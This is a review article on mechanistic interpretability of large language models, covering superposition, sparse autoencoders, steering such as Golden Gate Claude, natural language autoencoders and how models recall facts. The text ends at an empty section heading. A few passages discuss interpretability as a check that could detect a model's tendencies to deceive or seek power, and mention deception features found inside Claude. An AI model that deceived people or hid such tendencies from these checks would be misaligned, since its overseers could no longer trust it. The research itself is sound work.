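# What interpretability research learned about large language models in 2024–2025, and how much of them remains unexplained

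## Why is a language model hard to read, and what would count as transparent?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse engineer such networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Up to 2023 most of this work dealt with small or toy language models. In 2024 and 2025 researchers applied it to commercial ones.

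### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols; the surname Dursley, for example, can come out as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and gets a list of numbers. This list is the opening value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the bookkeeping in one line:

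$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $f_i^l$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" from the residual stream and compares it with a "key" from that position and from every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight the head gives to that position's "value", a third list of numbers. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix and passes each result through a simple non-linear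 function. The outputs of this function are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons in a layer as numbers in the stream at each position. The layer then multiplies the activations by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

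A language model's computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are mostly the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text the model processes. The model computes its activations from the weights and a particular text, so they differ from text to text. A developer can inspect both without restriction, which is far more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain.

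### Why every number is not yet an explanation

Complete access to a language model would help much more if a person had designed its mechanisms, but developers design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

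Training can produce strange methods. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and reading the weights one at a time would not have suggested it.

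Language models are also hard to read because of their size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, which is a small model by current standards. That number might still be manageable if each neuron stood for one thing, since researchers could then label the neurons and study how they connect, but most neurons do not. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), describes one neuron in a tiny language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For the same paper, one researcher scored a sample of neurons for readability without knowing which items in the sample were neurons. The median neuron got 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what it stood for. The sample was small and the model had a single layer,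 so the figure does not carry over to large models. The amount of mixing also varies within a model. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) in which early layers mixed many features, while middle layers contained some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, so that features overlap. A feature, in this usage, is a direction or unit in the activations that seems to stand for one concept or role. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to understand fully. The network receives a list of features $x$, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$, and has to recover the original:

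$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance. The simplest demonstration has five features, and $h$ has only two numbers. When the features are present most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

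The pentagon works because of the filtering step. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, its absent neighbour still reads about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). A slightly negative $b$ can push such faint false readings below zero, where ReLU erases them. This fails when several features are on at once, so each feature must be on only rarely. Interference is much easier to limit in larger spaces, because although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

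One reason to expect the same pressure in real transformers is that their neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to. In a 50-layer model where each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, 25 layers have written to the stream by the midpoint, which makes 100 neurons per dimension. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

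Neurons can also be mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still mixed. They explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose one neuron, either on or off, must help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three answers otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two answers, for an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The model therefore predicts better with the mixed neuron. By this argument, no amount of enforced sparsity will stop a language model's neurons from being mixed, which is why the group turned to extracting features after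 training instead.

Later work suggests that neurons are more useful for tracing a computation than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead cut the number of units needed to account for a behaviour by a factor of about a hundred. With a better method of scoring each neuron's influence, roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough for near-perfect performance on a test of subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence, from Tigges and colleagues, for the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agreement test is an easy case, since it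 consists of four sentence templates with a choice between two verb forms. Even when a behaviour depends on few neurons, each of them can also do unrelated work elsewhere, so these results don't overturn the view that most neurons lack a single meaning.

### Concepts as directions

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers at each position, which together define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, positive or negative, on the neurons. The further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding concept is present, and when several concepts are present their contributions add up. Elhage and colleagues argued that this format is natural for a transformer, because most of its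 computation is matrix multiplication and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

The classic evidence comes from older models that gave every word one list of numbers, called a word vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This arithmetic works less generally than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this type but under 30% on a larger and more varied test.

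By 2026 the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, had clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported, but Lee and colleagues object that almost no result could refute it, and that such a claim is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls it a family of hypotheses. This matters for much of the work of 2024 and 2025 because sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features) and most forms of steering assume that features are directions. Their successes are evidence that many useful directions exist, but cannot show that all features are directions.

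### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the residual stream of a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. Probes that classified the piece on each square as black or white were 62–75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when they instead classified it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board, but in terms the researchers had not at first thought of.

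A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe proves little about either. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because probes detect correlations in the activations and a model can encode a fact without acting on it.

Showing that a model uses a component to produce an output requires intervening on that component. Ablation removes or suppresses the component and records how the output changes. The crudest version sets the component to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found this noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's usual value as a kind of constant. It instead replaced each component with its average over similar sentences, which removes the information that varies between sentences and keeps the rest. If the output then changes in the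 expected way, the component mattered for that output. But a component can matter in ordinary operation even if removing it barely changes the output, because other components may take over its job. In the same study, some attention heads did this only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally did the job.

In steering, the researcher instead adds or strengthens a direction and watches how the model's behaviour changes. Bricken and colleagues used both tests on a feature for Arabic script. Suppressing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, the output fitted the feature's label. The best-known case of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of an Anthropic model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers amplified a feature for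 it. Steering shows that a direction can drive a behaviour, but ablation on ordinary text is the better test of whether the model normally relies on that direction.

### Four meanings of "transparent"

People who call a language model transparent, or hope to make it so, may have quite different achievements in mind.

Some people use "transparent" to mean that researchers have a catalogue of which concepts a model represents, and where. Such a catalogue is judged by whether its labels correctly predict when features are active, and by how much of the model's activity the labelled features account for. An accurate catalogue can still fail to explain any behaviour because, as Rai and colleagues note, a list of features does not show how the model derives them from the input or uses them.

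Others mean by transparency that they can trace the steps behind one output. They test the trace by changing a step and checking whether the output changes as the trace predicts. A trace that is correct for one prompt may not explain much about how the model handles another.

People concerned with safety often want to detect specified problems reliably. Amodei describes this as a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, among other faults, and says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The measure of success is a method's rate of hits and false alarms on cases not used to develop it. A method can succeed without strictly explaining the model. A probe that detects only a correlate of lying would be enough if the correlation held in the situations that matter, but that is hard to check without knowing why it holds.

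In the most demanding sense, a model is transparent when we can explain the whole of it well enough to predict behaviour nobody has tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Because of that "or", a useful tool for control can count as understanding even if most of the network remains unexplained. Two researchers can therefore agree on the definition and disagree entirely about how close the field is to meeting it.

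### The field at the start of 2024

The first successes came from image-recognition networks. Between about 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons that detected wheels or cars, and could show how the car neuron combined a wheel signal from the lower part of the image with other cues. In language models, Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021 how transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers continue a repeated phrase. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", one attention head marks the token "urs" as following a "D". A second, the induction head, finds that mark when it reaches the new "D" and copies "urs". They reported much less success with MLP layers. A year later, Wang and colleagues traced a behaviour in GPT-2 small, a modest but real language model from 2019. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the team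 identified 26 of its 144 attention heads that together find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. Their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. It also left the MLP layers unexplained, although disabling all but the first of them destroyed the behaviour. Researchers still used the task as a test bed in 2026, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

Researchers began to make progress on the MLP layers in 2023, when several groups applied sparse autoencoders to small models. Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons and extracted 4,096 features, most of them far easier to label than the neurons. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. They warned that this figure may overstate the method's success, because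 they expected each further improvement to require more and more features. So at the start of 2024 the field had a partial catalogue of features for a one-layer model and had traced a few computations in small models. Even the one-layer transformer, which Bricken and colleagues called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", had not been explained as a whole.

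## How are a model's concepts extracted from its activity?

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Bricken and colleagues used on their one-layer model, is based on the idea of superposition. If a language model stores its concepts as overlapping directions, its activations on a text should be a sum of the few directions relevant to it. An SAE is meant to recover those directions from the sum. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the method to much larger models, and it was still widely used in 2026.

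### Encoder, threshold and decoder

To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through a finished language model and collect the activations at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after the middle layer. This gives one list of numbers, $x$, for every token. The SAE processes $x$ in two steps. The encoder comes first:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

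Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature, and the multiplication measures how far $x$ points in that row's direction. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the readings up or down, and ReLU then acts as a threshold at zero. The result, $f$, holds one number per feature, its strength, and is much longer than $x$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

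Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths, called the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many features, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set how strongly. An SAE could keep the penalty low while still using many features by pairing tiny strengths with very long decoder directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Other groups fix the length of every direction at 1. The loss doesn't measure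 whether features match concepts, so researchers have to find out after training what each feature stands for, if anything.

### An example with three features

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and it stores three features in these directions:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Each direction has length 1 and lies 120 degrees from the other two. Assume the SAE has learned all three exactly, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has zero biases.

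If A alone is present at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder projects this onto the three directions, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The threshold sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct answer, (2, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (2, 0) exactly. Some wrong descriptions also reconstruct (2, 0) exactly, such as A at strength 3 with B and C each at strength 1. But those strengths sum to 5 instead of 2, so the correct description has a lower L1 penalty.

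Now suppose A and B are both present at strength 2. The activation is their sum, (1, 1.732), and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. After the threshold, the SAE's feature strengths are (1, 1, 0). These are the right features, but at half their true strength, because A and B partly cancel each other. The decoder therefore returns (0.5, 0.866), half of the activation. If C is also present at strength 2, the three directions cancel completely and the SAE detects no features.

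No choice of encoder weights and biases gets the single features and all the pairs right, so the best choice is one that gets the common cases right. The method therefore needs features to be rarely active together. If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then only about 2% of the cases where A is active also include B or C.

In the case of A and B, the encoder is at fault. Their strengths can still be recovered from the activation (1, 1.732), because giving each a strength of 2 is the only way to build it from two or fewer of the directions without negative strengths. A program that searched for the best combination separately for each activation could find this, but an SAE saves time by applying the same matrix and threshold to every activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026),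 a survey of 138 studies, lists this shortcut as one of several separate reasons why an SAE can miss a feature, along with too little training data on rare concepts and concepts that do not take the form of a single direction.

Interference stays low in real models because their activations have thousands of numbers, instead of two as in the example. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, includes SAEs for Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. These SAEs have 65,536 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active at once.

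### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also grows with their strength, so the SAE learns to underestimate the strength of every feature. In the example with A alone, let $\lambda$ be 1. If the SAE assigns A its true strength of 2, the reconstruction error is 0 and the penalty is 2, for a total of 2. If it assigns 1.5, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a lower total of 1.75.

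Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ highest readings and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. TopK lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$, and Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at the same sparsity. Its drawback is that it uses the same number of features for every token, whether a full stop or a difficult technical term.

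The JumpReLU version lets this number vary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give each feature its own threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts. A reading $z$ above the threshold passes unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

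The term $\lVert f \rVert_0$, the L0 penalty, is the number of active features, whatever their strength. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, a reading of 0.9 becomes 0 and a reading of 2 stays at 2. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would also remove the 0.9, but it would reduce the 2 to 1. JumpReLU is harder to train because a small change in a threshold usually doesn't switch any feature on or off, so it gives the training procedure no signal. The group used an approximate signal instead.

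*Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, as well as or better than TopK at equal sparsity. The choice of variant can matter less than its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ at 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ at 50. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model. An SAE can also reconstruct well without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide one could reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving every possible activation its own feature.

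### From one layer to commercial models

Three studies in 2024 tested whether the method would work on large models.

| Study | Model | Where the activations came from | Features per SAE | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | L1 |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | TopK |
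| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They chose its middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. Before the largest run, they trained many smaller SAEs and found that the loss fell predictably as they used more compute, so they could work out how many features to use and how long to train. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

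About 65% of the 34 million features in the biggest SAE were dead, meaning that they did not respond to any of 10 million sample tokens. Gao and colleagues got this down to 7% in their GPT-4 SAE, which they trained on 40 billion tokens. They did this partly by starting each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, and partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Their SAE therefore had more working features, roughly 15 million against 12 million, even though it had less than half as many in total. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, so extracting features takes more compute as models grow.

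These two studies established that SAEs produce meaningful features in commercial models, but the SAEs did not capture everything in the layers examined. The reconstructions for Claude accounted for at least 65% of the variation in its activations. When GPT-4 ran on reconstructed activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are also closed models, so outside researchers could not build much on the results. To fix this, Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, although they expected many of these to overlap. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations. Few university groups had the resources to do this themselves, but any of them could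 now download the SAEs.

### Finding out what a feature stands for

The usual way to label a feature by hand is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly, guess what they have in common, and then look for counterexamples. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature also responded to the same bug in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It ignored "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions but responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, which contain no typo, so it was not simply detecting typos. They concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code, and suspected that many other features cover further kinds.

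A label can be wrong because the feature is active where the concept is absent, or inactive where it is present. To check for the first error, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating texts for each of four features, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label very well and weak ones less so. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. The team had no systematic way to check for the second error, partly because it is hard to generate a fair sample of all the texts that involve a concept. They did spot-check the bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was strongly active each time.

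The group had picked those four features because they were easy to interpret. A fairer test used 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each, then used the label to predict its activity on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features the group sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had activity that correlated with the feature's above 0.3.

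Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system to label them automatically. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the language model and records where each feature is active. It then gives a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short excerpts for each feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and prompts it for a brief description. They put the cost at $200 per million features. When the second model is given only the strongest examples, it tends to write a crisp description that doesn't fit the weaker ones, but examples from the whole range of strengths can lead to a description too vague to be useful.

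Researchers score model-written labels in several ways. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, a model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real strengths. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less compute. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out which excerpts in a mixture activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in each excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but misses the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

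High scores can still be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" is too broad, but it scored highly in simulation because it covers every case in which the feature is active and the test barely penalizes false positives. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. The remedy is to test labels on near misses, such as "stop" in other phrases. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it passes such tests. They also cite a 2026 comparison in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights got average scores similar to those trained on ordinary models in several settings. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

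Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, they generated text with and without the feature amplified, and measured how much the amplified text helped a second model guess the feature's label. Unlike the scores based on input text, this method tests the feature's effect on the output.

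### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Templeton and colleagues also checked their labels by steering. They clamped a feature, which means that they fixed its strength at a chosen value $c$ while the model ran. If the feature's normal strength is $f_i$ and its direction is $d_i$, the change to the activation is:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

This kind of edit alters only one feature and leaves the rest of the activation as it was, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Clamping the code-error feature to three times its maximum made Claude predict an error message for a correct program. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

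Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In an account also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024), an outside user, reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

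The demonstration was good evidence for the label. Researchers had named the feature after the texts that activate it, and when they switched it on in texts where it had been inactive, the model behaved as the name implied. They did not change the prompt or the model's weights, so the effect must have come from the direction they added.

The demonstration was much weaker evidence about how Claude normally works. It set the feature to ten times its highest recorded strength, far outside the range that occurs in ordinary text, and activating a feature that strongly may have effects that it doesn't have at its usual strengths. Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change", which fairly describes the edit but not its effects, since the bridge came up in answers to most questions whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration also didn't compare the SAE with simpler ways of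 finding a direction to steer with, which have worked better in some later tests.

Anthropic suggested that the same technique could adjust features related to deception or dangerous code. Templeton and colleagues found such features and showed that they affect the output, but cautioned against inferring much from their existence. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so a feature for deception does not show that the model deceives anyone.

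### Methods in use in 2026

SAEs remain a standard tool, and both TopK and JumpReLU are still in use. The Qwen team used TopK for the SAEs in Qwen-Scope, which cover every layer of seven models. In one example, a model answering an English prompt drifted into Chinese. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU.

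*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 as the successor to its 2024 collection, also uses JumpReLU. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained the SAEs in a nested ("Matryoshka") fashion, in which the first features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the later ones. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts first and finer distinctions after them. The collection also contains transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and so describe a step of computation instead of a single state. Researchers outside Google have used the collection, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

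The main new method of 2026 is the natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which passes an activation through a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts, both adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. As in an SAE, training rewards good reconstruction. The group tested the method on three Anthropic models, the most recent being Claude Opus 4.6. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), its advantages are that people can read the output without a separate labelling step and that it can reveal concepts the researchers had not thought to look for.

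The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Training does not directly penalise these, because a false statement can still help the reconstructor recover the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the rate of verifiably false claims does not fall during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the standard training method, the descriptions gained more unsupported details as they became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description. In three families of open models, it slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping the gains in usefulness.

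*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on practical tasks, such as revealing knowledge that a model has not stated or detecting when it makes something up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training, but on some tasks it declined after long training. As with SAEs, better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a good explanation, and a fluent false sentence is harder to spot than a feature with no clear meaning.

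## How do models organise what they know?

Researchers have combined extracted features with older tools such as ablation and probes to study how a model retrieves a fact, which concepts it represents close together, and whether it has a separate copy of each idea for every language. They have studied the retrieval of simple facts longest.

### From the name to the answer

Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", a good language model continues with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, do this, using about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly. It describes three steps. In the early layers, the MLPs add many facts about Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of its name. The relation, "is owned by", then passes to the last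 token of the text, where the model predicts the next word. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out the owner from the facts stored at the name and copy it to the last token of the text.

The group used a method now known as the logit lens to see what had built up at the name. The method multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across many subjects, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The embeddings could not account for this, because when the group averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens and read the result in the same way, only about 4% of GPT-2's top 50 matched.

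To trace how the information moved, they stopped the last token from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking its attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token first. They saw attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of predictions, leaving about 30% unexplained even in these two models.

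### What later work changed

The outline has held up well. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as standard, with refinements. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle to late layers at the last token. LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a finished language model, used only the later site.

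The claim that MLPs contribute most to the early stage of recall is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers helped most, as Geva and colleagues would predict. In models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers helped more. The evidence for this difference is mixed, because one way of disabling those attention layers barely affected recall, and only a stronger intervention supported the claim. The four models they report in most detail are also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

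Facts also turned out to be more spread out than the phrase "early MLP layers" suggests. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing. They then tried to skip earlier layers, filling each gap with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If a skipped layer was needed, the answer would no longer be "German". In their illustration, the search could jump from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

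In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, retrieval of most facts ended in the early to middle layers, but it needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup route that was longer and deeper than the normal one. The experiments skipped whole layers, so they don't show whether attention or MLPs matter more in Qwen models.

The final step also relies on several separate mechanisms rather than a single lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which used a small set of facts, found that each mechanism adds some support for the right answer, but they are reliable only when combined.

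If one layer held a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this by altering a model's weights to rewrite facts. Success was essentially unrelated to where the standard tracing method had located the fact, and edits to layers 4–9 often worked even when the tracing pointed elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit can succeed at any stage the name has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain the finding and fit their own results.

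### Neighbours and circles

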